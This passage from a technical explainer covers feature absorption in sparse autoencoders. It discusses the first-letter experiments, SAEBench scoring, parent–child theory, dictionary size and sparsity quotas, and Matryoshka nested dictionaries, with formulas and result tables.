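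The proof compares only the dictionaries along this one path, so it cannot show what training will find. To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular concepts, one of which (the child) occurred only when another (the parent) did. The SAEs learned the predicted weights: the parent's encoder had a negative component along the child, and the child's decoder combined the two concepts. The team suggests that this mismatch between encoder and decoder could help researchers find absorption in real SAEs, or even recover the hierarchy, although a mismatch can have other causes.

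### Partial absorption

A feature that combines parent and child always adds them in the same ratio, but in a real model their strengths vary independently. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary in the artificial data, the parent feature became weakly active again, correcting the ratio. With both concepts at strength 1, the combined feature had strength 1.27 and the parent feature 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent feature was inactive again. The team calls this partial absorption.

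Absorption also occurs when the child doesn't always imply the parent. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent feature had strength 1.00 on inputs with only the parent and 0.67 on inputs with both. Many everyday categories have exceptions of this kind, so absorption is not confined to cases as strict as spelling.

### The same incentive under a quota

Absorption also helps a TopK SAE, which limits the number of active features to $k$ instead of penalizing them, because it frees a slot for another feature. Suppose $k$ is 2 and an input contains "dog", "corgi" and "asleep". A dictionary that uses a separate feature for each concept needs three, so it has to leave one out. If the "corgi" feature has absorbed "dog", the dictionary can reconstruct all three concepts from "corgi" and "asleep".

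Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE, whose quota applies to the average number of active features per input. Their artificial data had twelve concepts: a parent present on 40% of inputs, a child present on 60% of those, and ten others each present on 15% of all inputs. A faithful dictionary would need $0.4+0.24+10\times0.15=2.14$ active features on average, slightly more than the quota of 2. Absorption lowers the average to 1.90, which is within the quota, and the SAE learned the absorbed version.

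This also suggests why absorption becomes less common as L0 rises. When many features can be active at once, there is less to gain from dropping one, because the feature that takes its place adds little to the reconstruction.

Absorption differs from feature hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes. In hedging, a dictionary too narrow to hold two correlated features mixes part of one into the other.

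### The benchmark version of the test

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, turned the first-letter experiment into a benchmark. The researchers found that the original definition missed partial absorption and absorption shared among several features, which were common and in some SAEs made up most cases. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no count with a fraction, and dropped the ablation step so that the test would work at every layer.

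The new test looks at how much of the probe's direction each feature contributes. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ its unit-length decoder direction and $\mathbf{p}$ the unit-length probe direction, then the contribution is $a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}$. The score for a token is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}+\sum_{\text{main}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

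A token gets a score above zero only if the probe classifies it correctly and the main features supply less of the direction than the activation contains. The SAE's overall score is the average over all correctly classified tokens.

The two definitions treat the artificial example of partial absorption differently. The activation contained 1 unit of the parent's direction, and the parent feature supplied 0.22 of it. If the reconstruction was exact, the combined feature supplied the other 0.78 or so, which gives a SAEBench score of about 0.78. The original definition does not count this input as absorption, because the parent feature is still active.

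Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in the nested Matryoshka design, and decreased as L0 rose. It also increased with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million features. The result therefore does not depend on the original team's strict definition or choice of layers.

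The broader test no longer checks whether the model uses the absorbed direction, and its published settings are permissive. Any feature outside the main group can count as absorbing if it contributes a positive amount, so a feature unrelated to spelling can raise the score if it points even slightly towards the probe. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tightens the rule by allowing at most three absorbing features, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the probe. It also reports "full" absorption separately, for tokens on which the main features are inactive and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the direction. Absorption scores from different papers are comparable only if the settings match.

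Small differences in the absorption score are also hard to interpret because they may be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the noise in six other SAEBench tests and found that most of them could not distinguish similar SAEs, because the results varied more with the random seed and the stage of training than with the design. The audit left out absorption, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than general quality, so its noise level is less well known. A consistent trend across many SAEs and widths is much safer evidence than a small advantage for one design.

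### When a parent replaces its children

The first-letter experiments show that sparsity can stop a parent feature from firing, but sparsity can also remove the child features. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out when a dictionary should keep a parent such as "fruit" and lose its children "apple", "banana" and "pear". They also call this absorption, although it runs in the opposite direction.

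Their model is a family of $K$ children with a shared parent direction $\mathbf{v}$. Each child also has its own direction $\mathbf{r}_i$, perpendicular to the parent and to the other children, and a number $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ:

$$\mathbf{u}_i=\mathbf{v}+\alpha\,\mathbf{r}_i$$

Each child is present in an input with a fixed probability, independently of the others. If $k$ children are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors, which contains $k$ copies of $\mathbf{v}$. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every active feature, regardless of how strongly it activates.

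Zhang and colleagues compare two extreme dictionaries. One has a feature for each child and none for the parent, and the other has only the parent feature:

| Dictionary | Active features | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children only | $k$ | $0$ | $\lambda k$ |
| Parent only | $1$ | $\alpha^2k$ | $\alpha^2k+\lambda$ |

The parent-only dictionary loses what distinguishes the children, but pays for only one feature. The costs are equal at

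$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

and above that price the parent alone is cheaper. With three children present and $\alpha=0.5$, the boundary is $0.25\times3/2=0.375$. At a price of 0.3, the children cost 0.9 and the parent 1.05. At a price of 0.5, the children cost 1.5 and the parent 1.25.

The children-only dictionary has no absorption in this sense, but it is close to complete absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it, because every child feature contains its own copy of $\mathbf{v}$ and no parent feature is ever active. Raising the penalty on active features also seems to have opposite effects in the two accounts, since it removes the children in one and stops the parent from activating in the other.

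Whether the parent feature can give a lower loss depends on how many of its children occur together. When only one child is present, using the child's own feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss and using the parent feature adds $\alpha^2+\lambda$, so the child's feature is better for any $\lambda$. This is the case in the first-letter task, where each token is a single word, and usually for kinds of things, since a dog is either a corgi or a greyhound. The boundary applies to activations that contain several siblings at once, as they might in the middle of a list of fruits.

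Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem concerns which directions a dictionary contains, not whether a feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. They attribute these failures to the penalty on activation strengths, but the failures also occurred in the BatchTopK experiment, which used no such penalty.

### Testing the boundary

Zhang and colleagues first checked the formula on artificial data, using 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$ with 20,000 inputs each. For each combination, they found the sparsity penalty at which using the parent gave a lower loss than using the children on at least half of the inputs with two or more children. The formula, applied to the most common number of children, predicted this penalty with an error of at most about 5%. The test computes the same two losses that the formula compares, so it mainly confirms that the most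 common number of children can stand in for the whole mixture.

Trained TopK SAEs are a better test because they can learn other dictionaries. On a smaller grid, the switch came within one unit of the predicted quota in 12 of 16 cases. All four misses were in families of 16 children, where the SAEs learned a parent feature along with features for what distinguished some of the children. Park and colleagues recommended this kind of dictionary, which the two-way comparison leaves out.

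The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues fixed a prediction for Pythia-160m, a small open model, before looking at the results. They took 50 families of nouns from WordNet, recorded the strongest SAE feature on every member, and calculated the share of each family's members that had the same strongest feature. They expected families with a low boundary to have a high share, because a common parent feature would be the strongest on most members. The prediction required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the boundary and the share, but the result was +0.41.

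Family size explains much of the failure. Even if every member of a family has a different strongest feature, the most common winner still has a share of a quarter in a family of four and a tenth in a family of ten. Small families therefore score higher automatically, and the formula also gives them higher boundaries. But after the researchers subtracted this baseline, the correlation was close to zero, so the corrected test didn't support the theory either. A replication that included the larger Pythia-410m also failed.

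The team then developed another measure on the same 50 families. It compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how closely they match its individual members' directions. After controlling for family size, the measure's correlation with the boundary was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. Without changing the procedure, they applied it to new families and got −0.605 and −0.914. Families with randomly exchanged members almost never gave correlations this strong.

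The second measure also succeeded on new families, so it did not merely fit the first 50. But the researchers chose it after their original test had failed, and it computes the shared direction by a different method at each layer. With the layer 6 method, the layer 11 result was no stronger than chance. The formula also requires the number of children present on an input, but the researchers used the size of the family instead. For families of 4 to 10, the factor $K/(K-1)$ ranges only from 1.11 to 1.33, so with size held constant the predicted boundary is little more than $\alpha^2$, the spread of the members around their shared direction. The result shows that an SAE's directions lie closer to the shared direction in tightly grouped families, as the boundary predicts, but simpler explanations would predict this too.

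A steering experiment also did not distinguish parents from children. Adding either the parent's direction or a child's direction to the activations at layer 6 raised the model's preference for the parent category by the same amount, 0.0523. *HiPACE* is therefore most useful for explaining when a general direction efficiently summarizes several things at once. It does not estimate how often real SAEs lose specific features.

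### A detector with a blind spot

Suppose someone uses the parent feature from the earlier example to detect the parent concept. The concept is present on 30% of inputs, and after complete absorption the feature is active on 20%. Every detection is correct, but the feature misses a third of the cases, namely every input that contains the child. Lowering the detection threshold would not help, because the feature's activation on those inputs is exactly zero. With partial absorption, a lower threshold might help, at the risk of more false positives.

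The usual ways of checking a feature are poor at finding such gaps. Researchers typically label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and all of those texts fit the label even if the feature has been absorbed. The S detector looks convincing on "snake" and "steam". To discover that it misses "short", researchers have to think to check inputs on which it is inactive.

Interventions can fail in a similar way. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for a word's true first letter and switching on the feature for another letter. With the best SAEs, this had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain the failures, although other causes are possible.

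One commenter in the online discussion of *A is for Absorption* wondered whether this is a defect, since the feature might be consistent if it were labelled "starts with E, except 'elephant'". But a correct label would have to list every exception, and the exceptions vary from one SAE to another. Someone replied that absorption also complicates circuits, which are diagrams of how features work together to produce an answer. A spelling circuit would need the main E feature plus a separate feature for every absorbed word, when one feature should have been enough.

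Other commenters worried that spelling is an unusual case. The sparsity argument applies whenever a common concept accompanies rarer ones. One respondent suggested nouns as a likely example, since "dogs" and "cats" could each absorb "noun", but said this still needed experiments. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* has since extended the test to families of concepts, though most published absorption scores still come from first letters.

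With labelled examples, you can find the cases an absorbed feature misses and add the features that cover them. You can also train a probe on the same labels, and in the first-letter task the probes outperformed every SAE. An SAE would be most valuable as a detector where there are no labels, as with deception by a language model, but then nobody can check which cases its features have absorbed.

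## Whether larger flat dictionaries recover the general concepts

Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, which is evidence against the simplest fix for these gaps, making the flat dictionary large enough to hold "dog" as well as every breed. Two other studies reached opposite conclusions about what a dictionary gains as it grows. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no size is the right one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that larger dictionaries recover more and more of a model's true features, including general ones that smaller dictionaries had lost.

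### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it divides into simpler ones). To test for completeness, they trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They then added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching.

A stitched feature adds one more term to the reconstruction. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the smaller SAE's error on some input and $\mathbf{c}$ is the new contribution, the squared error changes by

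$$\|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{c}\|^2-\|\mathbf{e}\|^2=\|\mathbf{c}\|^2-2\,\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

When a feature from a larger SAE is added to a smaller one, the reconstruction error falls if the feature supplies missing content and rises if the smaller SAE already had that content, because the reconstruction then contains it twice. Leask and colleagues call features that lower the error novel features and those that raise it reconstruction features.

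Testing every combination would take too long, so Bussmann and colleagues used a shortcut. They counted a feature in the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE (43%) were novel compared with the 768-feature SAE, somewhat more than the third they quote. One novel feature responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel features to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed some content altogether.

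Reconstruction features have to replace existing features, so the researchers linked features from the two SAEs whose similarity exceeded the cut-off, then swapped whole linked groups. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active features. Much of a larger dictionary therefore represents content the smaller one already covered, but with fewer active features.

The cut-off sorts features into two kinds, although similarity is a matter of degree. If "dog" is $(1,0)$ and "corgi" is $(1,1)$, their cosine similarity is 0.71, so the corgi feature counts as a reconstruction feature even though its second coordinate is new to a dictionary that has only "dog". On two Gemma-2-2B SAEs, a cut-off of 0.4 best separated the two kinds.

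### Features made of other features

Besides ordinary feature splitting, Leask and colleagues found features in the larger SAEs that each resembled several features in a smaller one. In the example they use to explain this, a small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active on each input. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", so that only one is active on each input. Sparsity favours these combined features even if colour and shape are unrelated.

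To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the direction for rugby into features for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

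The decompositions are suggestive but rough, explaining 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so a general idea of the topic would often have been enough to identify the right one.

The results also leave open whether GPT-2 represents "Einstein" as a distinct concept or only as a combination of more general ones. In the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, even a distinct specific concept contains the vectors of the general concepts above it. The unexplained 45% could hold what is particular to Einstein.

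The parts closely resembled the features of ordinary SAEs similar in size to the meta-SAE. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. They concluded that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones are not atomic, and recommended trying several sizes and choosing the best for each task. In their probing tests, the relationship between size and accuracy differed across eight datasets, which fits that advice.

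Every GPT-2 SAE in the experiment had the same sparsity penalty, and the average number of latents active on each input (L0) rose only from 35 to 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. If an accurate description of a text needs more features than that, training a larger dictionary strongly favors combining several features into one latent.

### A theory of true features

Peng and colleagues begin by assuming that a model's vectors really are sums of atomic features. For an input $x$, the vector is

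$$f(x)=A\,z(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

There are $M$ atoms with unit-length directions $\mathbf{a}_i$. The strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero on any input. The directions must also keep sparse combinations apart. For some fixed $\gamma>0$,

$$\|A\mathbf{v}\|\geq\gamma\|\mathbf{v}\|\quad\text{for every }\mathbf{v}\text{ with at most }2K\text{ nonzero entries}$$

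If two different descriptions with $K$ atoms each gave the same vector, their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries, and $A$ would send it to zero. The condition rules this out, so each vector has at most one description with $K$ atoms.

Their first theorem, which they checked in the proof-verification language Lean, extends this from descriptions to whole dictionaries. Any dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly needs at least $K$ active features. If it has fewer than $M$ features in total, it needs at least $2K$ active on some input. If it has exactly $M$ features and never needs more than $K$ active, its features must be the atoms.

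This result differs from the coloured shapes example, where nine combined features need only one active feature and the six basic ones need two, because the theorem assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs and that their strengths vary freely. A "blue square" feature reproduces the input exactly if "blue" and "square" are simply present or absent, but no single direction fits both an input where their strengths are 0.9 and 0.3 and another where they are 0.2 and 0.8. Whether combined features are efficient in a real model therefore depends on how independently the strengths of concepts vary.

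A real SAE is much smaller than the full set of atoms and learns from limited data. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common:

$$T(m)=\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_{\sigma(j)}$$

The symbol $\sigma$ puts the atoms in order from most to least common. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

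$$p_i\geq C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. As $m$ grows, the tail shrinks and more atoms pass. The theorem requires each atom to occur without any given other atom reasonably often. It also requires the SAE to use the correct quota $K$ and to come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error.

The number of atoms the theorem guarantees can be small. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, the tail is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so even with $C=1$ the guarantee covers only the first $\sqrt{m}$ atoms, or about 23 for a dictionary of 512 features and 362 for one of 131,072. The researchers trained SAEs on artificial data and found that these recovered far more atoms, and they expect that a stronger theorem is possible. For general concepts, the order in which atoms are covered matters more than the number covered, because a parent is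 always at least as common as its child.

### What the theory settles about parents and children

Kinds of things break the requirement that each atom occur without the others, since no corgi occurs without a dog. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If $p_i$ is now the share of inputs that contain family $i$, and $T$ is the tail over families, the condition becomes

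$$p_i\geq C\,T\big(\lfloor m/3\rfloor\big)$$

The 3 appears because each family needs three features, one for the parent and one for each of its two children. When the condition holds, the SAE has all three, and each is active on nearly the right inputs.

The theorem makes no such promise about directions. If child $j$ always implies parent $i$, the same vector has many descriptions. For any $\lambda\geq0$,

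$$z_i\mathbf{a}_i+z_j\mathbf{a}_j=(z_i+\lambda z_j)\,\mathbf{a}_i+z_j\,(\mathbf{a}_j-\lambda\mathbf{a}_i)$$

For example, let the parent's direction be $(1,0)$ with strength 1 and the child's be $(0,1)$ with strength 0.5, so the vector is $(1,0.5)$. With $\lambda=0.4$, the parent's strength becomes 1.2 and the child's direction becomes $(-0.4,1)$. The sum is still $1.2\times(1,0)+0.5\times(-0.4,1)=(1,0.5)$. You cannot determine from the data which child direction is correct, but each concept is active on the same inputs in both descriptions.

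A negative $\lambda$ gives the absorption that Chanin and colleagues derived, which does not reduce accuracy if both strengths are always 1. Peng and colleagues instead allow the child to be stronger than the parent. With a parent strength of 0.5 and a child strength of 0.9, complete absorption would require the parent feature to have a strength of $-0.4$, which is impossible, so absorption makes the reconstruction worse. It also does not improve sparsity, because the theorem's quota already has room for every atom.

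Both assumptions matter in practice because strengths in a language model may rise and fall together, and the researcher who sets the quota doesn't know $K$. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs that contain the parent alone, such as a text about dogs that mentions no breed.

### Persistent features in two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 from Google and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B from Nvidia. Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, which is used to search and compare texts by meaning. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts. The quota $k$ was 32 for sizes up to 4,096, 64 for the next three sizes, and 128 for the two largest.

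If larger dictionaries keep the common atoms and add rarer ones, many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. The researchers paired features one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, about 70% of directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. They also replaced three of the smaller dictionaries with versions whose quota was 128:

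| Dictionary size | Gemini, original quota | Gemini, quota 128 | Nemotron, original quota | Nemotron, quota 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 43% | 51% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 59% | 69% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 49% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. Many features also reappeared when the training data changed. The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, including one pair with and without datasets built from Wikipedia, and 26% to 59% of directions had a match. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15% had a match.

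These percentages show that the learned directions are far from arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence that general features still activate on all the inputs they should. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical directions and never be active on the same input, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. An absorbed parent is a milder case, because it keeps its direction but stops activating on some of its inputs.

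Peng and colleagues also compared activations, counting a feature as persistent if the correlation was at least 0.7. By that measure, about 60% of the Gemini features and 66% of the Nemotron features at size 4,096 persisted. This cut-off is lenient under Suvorikova and colleagues' model of splitting. If a feature keeps only a share $s$ of its original activity, measured by squared strength, its similarity to the original is $\sqrt{s}$, which is 0.71 for $s=0.5$. For rare features, the correlation is almost equal to this similarity, so a general feature could lose nearly half of its cases and still count as persistent.

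### Recovery against labelled categories

A better test of general features uses categories with known members, as the first-letter experiment did. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies:

- the first letter and first two letters of 200,000 English words
- the continent and country of 69,182 cities
- the scientific classification of 123,495 species, from kingdom down to genus

For each category, they chose the single feature and activation threshold with the best F1 score on half of the data, then measured F1 on the other half. Averaged over both models, F1 at every level of all three hierarchies was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features. Larger dictionaries also had more parent–child pairs in which both categories had a good detector. Unlike the persistence figures, these results show directly that large flat dictionaries can hold general and specific features together.

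A dictionary can detect a general concept only if the concept is present in the vector. For cities, the researchers embedded questions of the form "what continent is [city] in", because without the question no dictionary of any size could reliably detect the continent.

The letter "a" had an unusual history. The best "a" feature covered almost all words starting with "a" in the smallest dictionary, missed most of them in a medium-sized one and covered them again in the largest:

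| Gemini dictionary | Quota | Words in "ah-" | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 features | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 features | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 features | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium-sized dictionary, separate features for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" covered most of the missing words, and each of their directions contained some of the "a" direction. The "a" feature's own direction had barely changed, so comparing directions would hardly have revealed the loss. Several other letters showed the same drop and recovery.

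Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that small dictionaries learn "molecules", mixtures of atoms. If the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", a dictionary with room for one feature learns mostly "pet" with a little of each animal, and that feature is active on the whole family. With room for two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no feature covers both. With room for three, it can learn each atom separately. The researchers call the middle stage mesoscale feature splitting because it occurs only at intermediate sizes.

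This account better explains how the parent disappears than how it returns. If the strengths are fixed, two features reconstruct every cat and dog exactly, with only one active on each input. Adding a third feature for the parent would not improve accuracy and would require a second active feature on every input. The parent becomes useful again only if the strengths vary and the quota allows another active feature.

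### The role of the quota

The largest dictionary in the table had 64 times as many features as the medium-sized one, but it could also use four times as many on each input. To separate the two changes, Peng and colleagues retrained Gemini dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features with the largest dictionary's limit of 128 active features per input, and the dip disappeared. They concluded that splitting may mainly result from too strict a limit. They did not retrain the 2,048-feature dictionary, but the change in the others is hard to explain by size alone.

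This suggests that a flat dictionary of moderate size can keep a general feature if it allows enough active features per input, but it weakens the claim that enlarging the dictionary is enough to recover missing general features. It could also explain Leask and colleagues' findings. Their largest GPT-2 SAE had only about 44 active features per input, so the sparsity penalty may have forced the "Einstein" feature to combine several concepts. They did not test this by training the large dictionaries with looser sparsity.

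The correct quota is hard to find. Raising it to 128 removed the dip, but it also made the small dictionaries' directions less persistent in five of the six comparisons in the table of matches. High L0 also brought false activations in the first-letter experiment. Tuning a threshold, as Peng and colleagues did for each feature, can exclude weak false activations, but it requires labels.

Artificial data give some idea of how precisely the quota must be set. Peng and colleagues generated inputs with exactly eight active atoms and trained SAEs with quotas from 1 to 32. The SAEs could still recover the atoms with some error in the quota. When the quota was much too small, the features' activations became inconsistent across SAE sizes even where their directions persisted, so stable directions do not show that the quota is right.

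Similarity between the directions of related features may be a better warning, because mixtures that contain the same atom point in similar directions. Among the Gemini features for "a" and its two-letter prefixes, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.14 at 32,768 features to 0.01 at 131,072. The quota also doubled between those two sizes.

### Embeddings and language models

Peng and colleagues suggest a natural next test on the residual stream, the vector that a language model passes from layer to layer. An embedding summarizes a finished text, while a residual-stream vector belongs to one token and must also help predict later ones, so the atoms learned from each may behave differently.

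Results from language models are less encouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features. Peng and colleagues found that agreement between random starts in the Gemini embeddings fell from 87% with 4,096 features to 55% with 32,768.

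The theory predicts only that the most common atoms will recur, so the 30% figure doesn't refute it. Thirty percent of 131,000 is about 39,000 features, more than a 32,768-feature dictionary contains. But a feature picked from such an SAE may not be one of the stable ones. The first-letter results are a more direct problem for the theory, because absorption in Gemma Scope kept increasing as dictionaries grew to a million features. Peng and colleagues would attribute this to overly strict sparsity. The fall in absorption at higher L0 is consistent with that explanation, but their experiments don't include a language model's internal layers.

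### Links added after training

A flat dictionary that recovers both "dog" and "corgi" still does not record how they are related. To build hierarchies, Peng and colleagues counted how often the features of the largest Gemini dictionary were active together across all 90 million texts. They linked a parent to a child if the parent was active on at least 70% of the texts where the child was active, with a margin for sampling error, and the child was active on at most half of the texts where the parent was active.

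The first condition is activation coverage. To guard against its known weakness, the researchers also required the parent to be active at least five times as often on the child's texts as on texts in general, which excludes any parent active on more than a fifth of the corpus. They then removed links that skipped a level, so "food" links to "cheese" and "cheese" to "cheddar", but "food" does not link directly to "cheddar". This left 114,762 parent–child pairs.

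A feature can keep several parents in this graph, which avoids one limitation of a tree. The counts show which features occur together and which is broader, but the narrower concept is not always a kind of the broader one. The examples that Peng and colleagues selected include a plausible chain from food to potatoes to hash browns, but the food hierarchy also contains a feature for the standard sentence about "Percent Daily Values" on nutrition labels, and the music hierarchy places John Coltrane under jazz.

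## Matryoshka autoencoders and nested dictionaries

Peng and colleagues kept general features by allowing a larger number of active features on each input. Another approach changes the loss instead of this number. In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima and a team led by Bart Bussmann separately proposed training a dictionary so that its first part also works as a smaller dictionary. They then collaborated, and Bussmann and colleagues named the result a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls.

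### One loss for several dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, but the order of its features matters. Bussmann and colleagues choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of sizes. For each size $m$, they reconstruct the activation from the first $m$ features alone, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2$$

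A small additional term keeps features from becoming permanently inactive. In their main experiment, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features therefore contribute to all five reconstructions, and the last 34,816 contribute only to the one that uses the full dictionary.

Suppose "dog" is among the first 2,048 features and "corgi" comes much later. In an ordinary SAE, "dog" can be inactive on corgis without raising the reconstruction error, because the "corgi" feature can include the dog direction. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest reconstruction has no "corgi" feature, so its error rises if "dog" is inactive. The encoder computes each feature's strength only once, so "dog" must then be active in the large reconstruction too. If the "corgi" feature also included the dog direction, the large reconstruction would add that direction twice. Reconstruction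 is therefore more accurate if "corgi" represents only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

The earlier example of absorption shows how strong this protection is. The parent was present on 30% of inputs and the child on 10%, and $\delta$ ran from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption. Let the inner level contain only the parent feature. On inputs with the child, that level misses the child's own direction and a share $\delta$ of the parent's, so its average error is $0.1(1+\delta^2)$. The full dictionary still has no error. With a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ at both levels, the total loss is

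$$0.1\,(1+\delta^2)+\lambda\,(0.7-0.2\,\delta)$$

The loss is lowest at $\delta=\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the parent feature keeps a strength of 0.9 on inputs with the child. Without the inner level, its strength would fall to zero. A little absorption still lowers the loss, but the amount is too small to make the parent feature miss any cases.

Nesting protects against absorption only between levels. If "dog" and "corgi" are both among the first 2,048 features, every reconstruction includes both, and "corgi" can absorb "dog" as it can in a flat dictionary.

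### From a toy tree to Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child could be present only if its parent was. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 features each, choosing the sizes of the inner levels at random at every training step. Parent features in the ordinary SAE were inactive whenever one of their children was active, but in the Matryoshka SAE they stayed active. The directions the Matryoshka SAE learned matched the true ones except for slight mixing of related features.

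They found the same contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the closest match was not active on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 features had both the separate name features and a general feature that was also active on those names.

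The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 65,536 features. With an average of 40 active features per token, the results on the first-letter task and on reconstruction were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka features also shared less content. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which break feature directions into parts, on dictionaries of 36,864 features. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions but 42% in the Matryoshka directions. This would be expected if the "comma" feature no longer also encodes "punctuation mark".

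The researchers ran two tests of whether switching off a few features removes one concept without affecting others. In the first, they trained a classifier on biased data in which, for example, profession and gender always went together, then removed the features for gender and measured whether the classifier became better at recognising professions. In the second, they removed the features for one class and checked that only the classifier for that class got worse. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than all six alternative designs on both tests. They also beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level on 35 tasks that required detecting a concept from a single feature, but they beat the other designs only at low L0, where few features are active per input.

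When the Matryoshka autoencoder's reconstructions were fed back into Gemma, the model's predictions were about as good as with the other designs, at least at higher L0. Training took about 50% longer. On models trained to play chess and Othello, the method showed no clear advantage and did slightly worse at high L0.

Using nested levels matters more than how many there are. Three levels gave better reconstruction but more feature absorption than five. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly further, but the features became harder to interpret and Gemma's predictions got worse.

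The method has since spread to large public collections. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which cover Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, use a Matryoshka loss. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the training does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

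### Nesting the number of active features

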